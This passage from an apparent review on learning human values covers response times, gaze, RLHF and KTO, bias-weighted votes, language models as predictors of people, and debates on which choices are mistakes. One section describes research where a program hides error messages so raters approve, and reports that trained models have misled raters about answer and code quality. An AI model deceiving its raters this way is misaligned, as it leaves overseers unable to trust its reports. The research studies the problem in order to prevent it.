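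Results with real response times are mixed. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) estimated the average preferences of 98 people who had chosen between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. It used random samples of up to 5,000 choices from a pool of 13,793. With the largest samples, the estimate using response times scored about 0.998 for similarity to the target, where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.993 for choices alone. The target was an average of estimates from each person's choices, so the test doesn't show that either method found what people really value. The response-time method also assumes that everyone is equally cautious.

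In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) studied ratings of language-model answers by 227 crowdworkers. They found that response times were no use as a guide to the strength of a preference, even when they compared each rater's times only with that rater's other times. The raters also had to state how strong each preference was and justify it, which may have hidden the time they took to choose. Agreement between raters was a better guide, and using it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

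### Where people look

An eye-tracker can show which options a person noticed. With data showing that the shopper never looked at the cheaper peanuts, Freedman and colleagues' robot could have left them off the list of options she had considered.

Gaze is harder to use as a measure of value because it may influence a choice as well as reflect it. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that people look longer and more often at the image they go on to choose, and that a model using gaze predicted their choices with 68 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Reading Decisions from Gaze Direction during Graphics Turing Test of Gait Animation* (2025) describes an experiment by Shimojo and colleagues in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. They looked more at the face they would choose, especially when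 the two were about equally attractive, and the researchers suggested that looking helps to form the preference.

The attentional drift-diffusion model allows for this possibility by giving less weight to any option the person is not looking at. If she likes two options equally but something draws her eye to one, she will tend to choose it, and a learner without gaze data will wrongly infer that she prefers it. *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that researchers who use the model normally ask people to rate the options beforehand and treat the ratings as known. Gaze then helps to explain choices between options whose values the researchers already have.

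Real gaze data are expensive, so some developers use a substitute. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026) builds on a system that predicts where readers would look in a text and gives those predictions to the reward model. The predictions might improve the model's scores, but they are based on the text alone, so they can't show what a particular rater overlooked.

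### Decisions with known odds

A learner that knows the odds a person faces can work out how she weighs one kind of mistake against another. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating a healthy patient and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. The expected loss is c(1 − q) from treating and (1 − c)q from not treating, so the doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. To infer c, the learner only needs to find the probability at which she switches from not treating to treating.

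To find c to within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (d · ε)

decisions, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If every q from 0 to 1 is equally common, d is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the learner needs 738. If the doctor always knows who is having a heart attack, no number of decisions will do, because she makes the same choices whatever c is.

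The result also covers some doctors who decide badly, such as one who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner knows which facts she ignores, it needs no more decisions than before, as long as there are as many cases near her threshold. If it has to discover which facts she ignores, it can still succeed under further conditions, but it needs many more decisions.

This inference requires the doctor's beliefs to be accurate, given the facts she uses. Suppose she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, so that c is 0.2, but always estimates the odds of a heart attack at half their true value. She will then start treating at a true probability of one-third, and the learner will infer that she considers a missed heart attack only twice as bad. To avoid this error, the learner would have to ask for her probability estimates as well, or give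 her the probabilities.

### Changing one part at a time

A good experiment changes one part of the explanation and keeps the rest fixed. News changes the walker's belief, the menus change what she considers, and a prize of known size changes what is at stake. Hahn and colleagues follow the same principle by using two noise levels.

Better statistics are a poor substitute for data that separate values, beliefs and limits. Spektor and Kellen (2018), in *The relative merit of empirical priors in non-identifiable and sloppy models*, describe a participant in a gambling experiment whose choices fitted two accounts equally well. Either he had a good memory and chose consistently, or he had a poor memory, chose inconsistently and worried more about losses. Some researchers hoped to settle such cases by starting from the range of estimates found in earlier studies. In Spektor and Kellen's simulations,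 this didn't reliably recover the true parameters, and small changes to the experiment worked clearly better. The earlier estimates may be ambiguous in the same way, and even accurate ones don't show how one parameter trades off against another.

Changing one part at a time also helps to answer Bowers and Davis's charge that modellers adjust their assumptions after seeing the results. A researcher who fits u, p and m to the walker's three rates will usually get a perfect fit, so the fit alone does not support the model. But the fitted values also predict what she will do in a fourth condition, when she sees both menus and hears that the café is open. She should choose the café 33 per cent of the time under low value, 86 per cent under doubt and 81 per cent under inattention. If the fitted values indicate inattention but she chooses the café half the time, the model is wrong. The test needs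 a new condition because all three explanations predict the same 30 per cent for ordinary lunches.

Researchers could run a similar test on the goalkeepers who dive too early. They could ask the keepers how often waiting leads to a save, then watch them in private practice, where nobody will blame them for standing still. If the keepers know the odds and still dive in private, fear of looking idle is a poor explanation. A researcher could still defend it by supposing that the keepers imagine a crowd, but would be adding that assumption after the prediction had failed.

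Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair would also pass every such test, because their theorems cover behaviour in all situations, including these experiments. The tests separate values from beliefs and limits only if the learner already assumes that people try to get what they value.

### Outcomes that nobody can stage

The walker's lunches are easy to study because the café opens most days and she knows what the food is like. Researchers cannot repeatedly vary whether Mr Smith's wife survives, or let someone try several careers from the same starting point before choosing one. People also care about what happens after they die. For outcomes like these, researchers have to describe a situation and ask people what they would do.

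The description brings back the confusion between beliefs and values. As Weber notes in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"*, any scenario a researcher describes is bound to be incomplete, because real decisions have so much context. Suppose a researcher asks a woman whether she would move to another city for a higher salary, and she says no. She may care little about money, or she may have assumed the flat would be small and the commute long. The researcher can specify the flat and the commute, or ask what she assumed, but she will have made assumptions about other details too.

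If the outcome is also unfamiliar, she may have no settled value and may form one while she answers. Asking again with different details could then change her value as well as her belief, and she may never make a real choice that could be used to check the prediction.

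## Learning from people's ratings of language-model answers

Developers turn raters' votes between pairs of answers into training in two steps, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, set out in their standard form. In the first step, developers fit the reward model, the network that gives each answer a score r, by making this quantity small for every vote:

−ln σ(β · (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

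Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), so this is the Boltzmann rule with two options, usually with β = 1 for every vote. In the second step, developers adjust the language model's policy π to maximise the average of

r(answer) − κ · ln(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

where π₀ is the policy before this training and κ sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/κ). This is the rational-inattention formula again, with the original model as the default and κ as the price of attention.

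### Which mistakes become reward

Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to people as a bright philosophy graduate who, as a student, was concerned about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

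If three raters in four make this mistake and β = 1, the reward model scores the wrong answer higher by ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If only one in four makes it, the right answer scores higher by the same amount. Random slips therefore narrow the gap between two answers, but a mistake that most raters share changes which one scores higher.

Training can then make the mistake more common than it was among the raters. With κ = 0.04, which Horter and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. Real training stops well short of this, but in one of their experiments, where a quarter of the votes were for the right answer, the trained model still gave that answer only 1.8 per cent of the time.

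### Setting β for each comparison

Horter and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving each vote its own β. A second language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the vote, and then

β = σ(k · (θ − D))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a vote with D = 0.3 had a β of 0.95 and a vote with D = 0.5 had a β of 0.05.

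The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to provoke biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy. After the researchers removed questions about stereotypes, CogBias had about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to one correct answer and one biased answer. They then made up the votes on each pair instead of collecting them from people, normally assigning three votes to the biased answer for every one to the correct answer.

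The table shows how often the trained model answered correctly on CogBias. Before this training, it was correct 42.4 per cent of the time.

| Biased votes per correct vote | β = 1 for every vote | β set for each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did about as badly as fixing it at 1, and so did choosing random values. On BRU, the method scored 49.2 per cent, against 9 to 10 per cent with a fixed β. That was 8.3 points better than the untrained model, but the test had only 21 questions and the gain was not statistically significant. The method also worked with a different language model, which rose from 45.8 to 60.0 per cent on CogBias, and it did not significantly lower scores on an unrelated test of truthfulness. A model trained on BRU also improved on CogBias questions about anchoring, from 37.7 to 44.3 per cent.

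In the first row of the table, there is one biased vote for every correct one, so the votes cancel out and contain no information about which answer is right. The rise to 82.7 per cent must therefore come from the judge, which picked out the more biased answer in 82.2 per cent of validation pairs. Horter and colleagues compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a reward model trained on the judge's verdicts alone, so we can't tell how much the votes added.

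The method also fails on biases that the judge cannot reliably recognise. Compared with a fixed β, it raised accuracy by over 80 points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by a point at most for the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. Before training, the researchers had used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which the judge was reliably wrong, and reversed its scores for those. They also added random errors to the judge's scores until it was right only 57 per cent of the time. The resulting values of β still helped more than they harmed, though the researchers measured this from the values themselves, without training new models on them.

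All the questions had a correct answer, or at least one that the dataset's designers considered less biased, but many questions people ask language models have neither. Someone who prefers a reassuring answer to a blunt one may be making a mistake or may value reassurance, and the judge would have to decide which. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism but reply that they reinterpret votes only where decades of experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

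### Why a low β doesn't reverse a vote

In the Linda question, the wrong answer gets three votes and the right answer gets one. If β is 0.1 for all four votes, fitting them requires the wrong answer to lead by ln 3 / 0.1 ≈ 11 in the reward model, compared with 1.10 when β is 1. Lowering β for everyone therefore leaves the wrong answer ahead, which is why the fixed values all failed. If β is 0.05 for the three mistaken votes and 0.95 for the correct one, the right answer leads by about 2.5.

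The two answers to a question therefore need different values of β. Horter and colleagues confirmed this on BRU by setting β according to whether the question invited bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. Accuracy fell to 9.4 per cent, no better than with a fixed β.

However, the method needs at least one correct vote. If all four raters choose the wrong answer, any β above zero raises that answer's score, and a β of zero leaves the reward model with no evidence. The formula never gives a negative β, which would treat a vote for one answer as evidence for the other. A negative β would describe raters who get the Linda question wrong more often than right, and would let a learner infer the right answer from their mistakes. But if the judge wrongly suspected a bias, a negative β would turn a good vote into evidence for the worse answer, whereas a β near zero would only waste the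 vote.

Similarly, leaving out the days when the walker follows her noodle habit would not help a learner if she followed it every day.

### A loss function from prospect theory

Ethayarajh and colleagues changed the human model in another way, starting from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, are less sensitive to differences further from that point, and typically feel a loss 2.25 times as strongly as an equal gain.

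Their method, KTO, needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each answer. It defines an answer's reward as r = ln(π/π₀), which measures how much more likely training has made the answer, and assigns it a value of

σ(β · (r − z)) for a thumbs-up
σ(β · (z − r)) for a thumbs-down

Training raises the total value. The reference point z is the average reward of the model's own answers, and β now controls how quickly the value levels off.

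Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. KTO did as well as DPO or better for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a set of school mathematics problems, switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's score from 40.0 to 53.5 per cent.

These results show that KTO trains good language models, but they are weak evidence that it describes raters correctly. In prospect theory, people are loss-averse, meaning they weigh losses more heavily than gains. KTO weighs them equally by default, and when the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differ, the researchers recommend weights that give gains between 1 and 1.5 times the total influence of losses. They also leave out the theory's account of how people distort probabilities.

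KTO addresses a gap in comparisons, which reveal only differences in score. A rater choosing between two good answers may vote the same way as one choosing between two bad ones, whereas a thumbs-down for each answer would show that both were bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that reward functions can imply the same preferences in every comparison but different values relative to a fixed reference point.

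KTO also largely ignores answers with extreme rewards, which helps when a rater mislabelled an answer by accident but can lose evidence that is merely hard to learn from. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict each other, KTO moves towards the majority's answer if it weighs gains and losses equally, while DPO can end up favouring the minority's. Following the majority is useful if the minority voted carelessly, but it favours the wrong answer on the Linda question, where most people make the mistake.

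### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater can reason perfectly and still mislead the learner if she doesn't know what the language model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that installs software and can use a command that hides error messages, while the rater sees only the log.

Suppose a rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure reported in the log at −2 and a hidden failure at −5. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the program may have skipped it or hidden a failure. If she puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10 per cent, the silent log has an expected value of −0.5, so she prefers it to the log with the error message. She would prefer the error message only if she thought the chance was above 40 per cent. If the program did hide a failure, a learner that assumes she saw everything would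 wrongly infer that she prefers hidden failures to reported ones.

Lang and colleagues model the rater as Boltzmann-rational about the reward she expects given what she sees. With unlimited comparisons, the standard method then learns how good each result looks to her. They prove that when what she sees depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of two faults compared with the truly best policy. Under deceptive inflation, it looks better to her and makes her overestimate results by more on average. Under overjustification, it reduces how much she underestimates results but lowers the real reward. For example, a program may print a long log that she doesn't want, because otherwise she would suspect it had skipped a step. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to a supervisor that last week's work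 was done, leaving no time to plan next week's.

Knowing the rater's beliefs helps, but may not be enough to determine her values. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program was set to hide errors. Suppose the rater thinks both cases are equally likely and values such a log at 5. She might value each case at 5, or she might value the installation that would show errors at 0 and the one that would hide them at 10. Comparisons between logs can't distinguish these possibilities, just as the walker's lunches reveal only the product pu. In four tests with simulated raters, a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy three times, and the standard learner never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't determine which policy was best.

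*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes what a rater believes as a list of features, each present to some degree, because writing down her beliefs about every possible sequence of events is unrealistic. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. If the learner knows that a rater believed the hand had grasped the ball, it can attribute her approval to grasping rather than hovering.

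Lang and Forré assume that a rater's feedback is the sum of the values of the features, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. If she always believes two features are present to the same degree, we can infer only the sum of their values from her feedback. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs vary enough, across everything she sees, to cover all the combinations of features that could really occur. They suggest using large AI models to represent what raters believe, but have not tested the idea. The problem already matters in practice. They report that training has produced language models that mislead raters about the quality of answers and code when the raters lack time or expertise.

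Another approach is to change the raters. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of making people's choices fit the model the learner assumes. They showed people the quantities the model uses, trained them to follow the model, or reworded the question. Showing the quantities is only a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the reward function in advance. Rewording the question also made choices fit better, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. The researchers note that most feedback on language models concerns single answers, for which these preference models make nearly the same predictions, so their methods matter more for tasks with many steps. Training raters also helps only if it changes how they express their values without changing the values. A better fit doesn't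 show that it has done so, because a rater who has learned to apply a formula will fit it whether or not it describes what she cares about.

### Language models as models of people

Developers could ask a language model, trained on a large amount of text about human behaviour, to predict how people decide instead of choosing a formula for it. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, using models available in 2024 and 9,831 choices between gambles that people had already made. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the gamble of higher expected value and 0.61 with what people actually chose. People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the gamble of higher expected value. When GPT-4o was asked to predict what monkeys would choose, its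 answers were closer to what people had done.

They also asked the models to infer values from choices. Each model read descriptions of 47 choices between groups of sweets and judged how strongly each choice showed a preference for one particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's at 0.97. People's ranking correlated at 0.98 with that of a model that treats the chooser as rational apart from noise. A language model's interpretation of someone's choices may therefore sound right to an onlooker because the model and the onlooker both overestimate how rational the chooser was.

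One remedy is to train a language model on what people do. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did in all but one of the experiments they compared. The geometric mean of the probability it assigned to a person's actual choice was about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur also did well on some new experiments, including one that replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets.

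Critics doubt that Centaur works the way people do. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks or replaced them with an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur did worse with these changes but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two tasks, it beat those models even when it was given only the list of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as how often people repeat an answer. Ignoring a false instruction is sensible if the aim is to predict people who never received it. But a model that hardly depends on the task description is a poor guide to what someone would do if the task changed.

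Jeffrey Bowers, who had attacked Bayesian models as just-so stories, also criticises Centaur. The University of Bristol reports in *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* that he and his colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) adds that it behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment, and that successfully predicting behaviour does not explain it. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, which could fit almost any data with regular patterns. Binz and colleagues had some evidence against this last point. In economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves 64 per cent of the time, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics only 35 per cent.

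*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 20 recent language models predict people's responses in economic games, personality surveys and other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did best. General-purpose models were better at predicting the average response but made people's responses too similar. Models trained on behavioural data captured the variation better but were often worse at predicting individuals. Further training on varied data improved both.

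Language models' tendency towards rational answers depends on the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often give rational answers to questions about beliefs. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 made its own choices rather than predicting people's. It chose a gamble over a sure sum 99 per cent of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value, and 3 per cent of the time when it had the lower. Telling a model to be less rational doesn't reliably make it answer as people do. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), models told to act like people prone to bias showed strong biases on every problem, including two where the human participants had shown none.

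*Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant advance for a learner trying to infer one person's values. Centaur's data never followed the same person from one experiment to another, so the researchers had 591 people complete several kinds of tasks, such as choosing between gambles and dividing money with others. They then trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another. It predicted better than Centaur for people neither model had seen, even when the two tasks were of different kinds. The gains were modest, but they disappeared when the researchers gave the model another person's choices, so it had learned something about the individual.

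### Why better prediction isn't enough

A perfect predictor of the walker's lunches would give her a 30 per cent chance of going to the café. That prediction would be correct whether she dislikes the café, doubts that it is open or forgets about it. A perfect predictor of raters would likewise predict that three in four will get the Linda question wrong, and a developer who used its predictions as votes would train the same mistake into the language model.

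A predictor could still replace some experiments. If it reliably predicted what the walker would do with both menus in front of her, or after hearing that the café was open, the learner could distinguish low value, doubt and inattention without running those tests on her. But the predictor would need training data from people in similar situations, since one trained only on ordinary lunches could fit them perfectly and still be wrong about what she would do when shown both menus.

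Even Cross-Centaur's information about individuals does not settle whether their choices reflect their values or their mistaken beliefs. Someone who takes more risks than most people in two different tasks may enjoy risk, or she may overestimate her chances in both. The model can use the pattern to predict her next gamble without determining which is true, but a program choosing investments for her would need to distinguish the two.

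## Deciding which departures from rationality are mistakes

Suppose a learner has run every experiment it needs and can predict a person perfectly, including what she believes and how much effort she will put into a decision. It still has to decide which parts of its model of her are her values and which are obstacles to them. Her behaviour can't settle this, so the learner has to make a normative assumption.

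A tenant is deciding whether to read a lease before signing it. She knows that one lease in ten contains a clause she would object to, such as a penalty for leaving early, and that the landlord would remove it if she asked. Reading the lease takes an hour, and she behaves as if avoiding that effort were worth $80. If removing a bad clause is worth $600 to her, reading is worth 0.1 × $600 = $60, so she signs without reading.

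The effort may matter to her because she would rather spend the hour with her children. Or she may want to know what she is signing but be unable to keep her mind on legal prose, a limit she would want lifted. Or she may hardly care about the terms, in which case removing a bad clause might be worth only $50 to her.

An assistant program could read the lease and send her a note. The note takes $5 of effort to read and catches only half the bad clauses, because the rest matter only in light of plans she hasn't mentioned. Or the program could go through the lease with her line by line, which catches every bad clause but takes the full hour. The table shows what each kind of help is worth to her. The second row leaves out her effort because she would not want it to count there.

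| Why she signs unread | Program sends a note | Program takes her through the lease | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort is a cost she cares about | $25 | −$20 | send the note |
| Effort is a limit she would want lifted | $30 | $60 | take her through it |
| She hardly cares about the terms | −$2.50 | −$75 | let her sign |

A shorter lease would show whether she cares about the terms. If reading it took half an hour and $40 of effort, she would read it under the first two explanations but not under the third. Changing the lease's length would not distinguish the first two, because a model of her behaviour has the same $80 in both. In practice the $80 is probably a mixture, and only the total has to go into the model.

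The program can sometimes avoid the question. Under either of the first two explanations, sending a note that caught every bad clause would be at least as good as going through the lease. Which of the two is correct matters when the help still takes some effort from her.

### What the mind is adapted to

A resource-rational model treats signing a lease without reading it as a good use of limited time and attention. Calling it good requires an objective. Experimenters supply one by paying people for correct answers. Outside the laboratory, a learner looks for an objective that would make a person's habits of thought well adapted, and treats it as the person's reward function.

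Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this approach could in theory explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in an "ancestral" environment, which would give a learner a prior over planners. But they think doing this would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that the approach assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they say is certainly false.

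Suppose the tenant signs the lease quickly because the landlord is watching and reading every line would look distrustful. In a small band whose members depended on each other to survive, avoiding offence may have mattered more than checking the terms of a bargain. A learner that explains her haste as well adapted would infer that she values the landlord's good opinion, but she may never meet him again and may not care what he thinks.

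A defender of resource rationality can answer that evolution may have shaped people's cognitive limits without determining their objective. In Lieder and colleagues' anchoring experiments, people adjusted their estimates further when the experimenters raised the penalty for errors. Those penalties had no bearing on evolutionary fitness, so the participants must have been adapting their thinking to a goal they had just adopted. If people can do this in a laboratory, the objective behind their everyday reasoning may also be their own.

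This answer works best for procedures that people readjust as their goals change. It is weaker for fixed reactions, such as a fear of giving offence, and for habits learned from immediate rewards. Skipping the lease brings relief at once, while a penalty clause may not hurt the tenant for years, so she could get into the habit of skipping leases even if she cares a great deal about penalties. A learner would then find that her habit is very good at bringing relief, and would still have to decide whether she values relief.

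Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, recommend resource rationality mainly as a prior over the errors people make. They suggest that it may avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which a preference for simple explanations does not. It gives a learner reason to reject the reversed pair, since a mind that worked to get the worst results would be using its effort poorly. They also like that it allows for mistakes and gives more weight to choices people make after longer thought. On their account, a person's preferences correspond to what she would do if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. That is a normative assumption, and it does not follow from the idea that people use their computation well.

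### Choices with the mistakes taken out

Economists meet the same difficulty when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Other students, choosing between a mug and money, valued it at a median of $3.12. The gap seems irrational because both groups could go home with exactly the same things, but we can't tell from the gap which price is the mistake.

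In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) avoid having to choose. They count x as better for a person than y only if she never chooses y when x is available. They set aside ancillary conditions, their term for features of a choice, such as its timing or wording, that may affect what she does but that a planner treats as irrelevant to her welfare. For someone who gave both answers about the mug, their method would rank the mug above $3 and below $8 but would not rank it against $5. They show that these rankings never form a cycle, and that no other standard can rank more options without sometimes overruling the person's choices.

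The method gives no answer in many of the cases that matter here. If the tenant signs a lease without reading it at the landlord's desk but reads one that arrives by email, the method can't rank reading against not reading. An analyst can get an answer by discarding the choices made in one setting, but needs a reason to do so. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a person who prefers one option in advance and another when the moment comes. Some would trust her earlier choice because she made it away from temptation, while others would trust the later one because she didn't fully appreciate the reward until then. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that patterns of choice can't settle which one to trust. Evans and colleagues in effect sided with the earlier choice when they treated undiscounted utility as the doughnut eater's real preference.

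In a later article, Bernheim warns that definitions of a mistake are often circular. Analysts identify mistakes as choices that conflict with a person's true preferences, but infer those preferences from the choices that aren't mistakes. He proposes questioning a choice only when it rests on a misunderstanding of what the options lead to. In his example, Norma likes apples better than pears, but picks a yellow box of pears over a red box of apples because she misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. Her choice is a mistake because she was wrong about what the box contained, whereas an analyst who thinks she ought to like pears more merely disagrees with her taste in fruit.

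By this test, the tenant makes a mistake if she signs without reading because she thinks bad clauses are almost unheard of. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, as summarised by Infante and colleagues, propose a way to detect such errors. They infer a person's beliefs from bets, compare these with the true frequencies, and work out what the person would have chosen with correct beliefs. Suppose the tenant's bets imply that she thinks one lease in a hundred has a bad clause, and reading the lease takes $40 of effort. She doesn't read it because she thinks reading is worth only $6. With the correct figure of one in ten, reading would be worth $60, so she would read the lease.

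The method works only if her bets reveal her beliefs, and they may not. If money would mean less to Mr Smith after his wife's death, his bets make him look too hopeful about her survival, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that he has misjudged the odds. A tenant who knows the odds exactly but can't make herself read is not mistaken about anything in Bernheim's sense. His test therefore doesn't classify her choice as a mistake, whether the effort of reading is something she would rather avoid or a limit on what she can do.

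### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object to preference purification, their term for removing mistakes to find a person's underlying preferences. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions, and that the economist tries to see through this shell. Nobody has explained what psychological process would give the inner agent its consistent preferences.

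To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent on a cafeteria counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he can take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error of reasoning. His choices could then depend on the display as much as Joe's, so removing Joe's limitations wouldn't necessarily reveal a hidden preference.

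SuperReasoner is even less help with the lease. He would read it in an instant, so his choice shows what the tenant would do if reading took no effort. It can't show whether her effort should count, because using him as the standard already assumes that her effort is a limit.

The criticism also applies to corrections for how people treat probabilities. Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal for doctors who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor would fit prospect theory to the patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments, then remove the distortion of probabilities and the extra weight on losses. Infante and colleagues ask what error the patient has made, since people who are told that something has a 1 per cent chance will say 1 per cent when asked what its chance is. Tong and colleagues' theory offers a possible answer, because a person could repeat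 the number correctly while her brain encodes it with noise when she chooses. But a doctor who accepted this answer would be overruling the patient on the basis of a disputed theory.

Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as a customer paying more than necessary when energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs. A tenant who pays a penalty she could have had removed for free is in a similar position, except that finding the penalty would have taken effort. They would also let the doctor adjust the patient's answers to fit a workable model, as long as nobody describes the result as what the patient really wanted.

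Defenders of purification deny that they need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how she reasons. This avoids the odd psychology of an inner agent, but it doesn't determine which of the two prices for the mug to use, because either lowering the high one or raising the low one would make her attitudes consistent.

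### Preferences that people construct as they choose

The tenant may have no fixed figure of $600 in her head. Bernheim thinks that a person adds up the many aspects of her experience only when something calls for a total, such as a choice or a question. At one moment she may be troubled by a financial setback, pleased by a good wine and irritated by a mosquito bite, without any overall sense of how well she is doing. The weights she gives these aspects may depend on what the situation brings to mind. Her totals may be roughly consistent because she adds in similar ways each time, but Bernheim thinks it is a mistake to take "true preferences" literally.

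Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people construct preferences. To do this, a person in their model first evaluates the options by separate standards, such as honesty, beauty or health, then weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and finally decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them. For example, someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither option better, without finding them equal. A single reward function can't represent this, because it must score one option higher than the other or score them equally.

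They therefore reject preferences as the target for AI systems. A general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant, and other systems should follow standards that suit their roles. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these standards. The program would then have a reason to act without solving the puzzle about the $80. For instance, people might agree that a good assistant always mentions an unusual penalty clause, as a good lawyer would, regardless of what one might infer about the client's values from her record.

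But a standard of this kind doesn't determine how hard to press a client who declines the lawyer's help. The assistant also has to know which clauses would matter to her, so it still has to infer some of her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that decisions alone contain enough information for this. They suggest combining models of human reasoning with what language models have learned about words such as "helpful" and "honest". This may help a program understand what a fair lease is, but not how much time this tenant would spend to get one.

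### What people endorse on reflection

One possible normative assumption is that a departure from rationality is a mistake if the person would reject it after thinking it over. This assumption can distinguish between the first two rows of the table, which the tenant's behaviour with leases can't. The program could ask her on a quiet day whether she is content to sign leases unread or wishes someone would make her read them.

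Savage once corrected himself in this way. The economist Maurice Allais had asked him to make two choices:

- $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- An 11 per cent chance of $500,000, or a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, Savage took the certain sum in the first choice and the gamble with the larger prize in the second, which violated his own theory. He then imagined that a draw from 100 numbered tickets decided the prizes. In each choice, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took, so only the other 11 could matter. On those tickets, he was choosing both times between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He preferred the $500,000, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected an error.

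Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but doubt that it revealed a preference he already had. He had added a third choice, felt surer about it, and changed his second choice to agree with it. A different line of thought could have led him to change the first instead. Reflection therefore gives a clear answer only when different lines of thought reach the same conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly unaware of their own biases.

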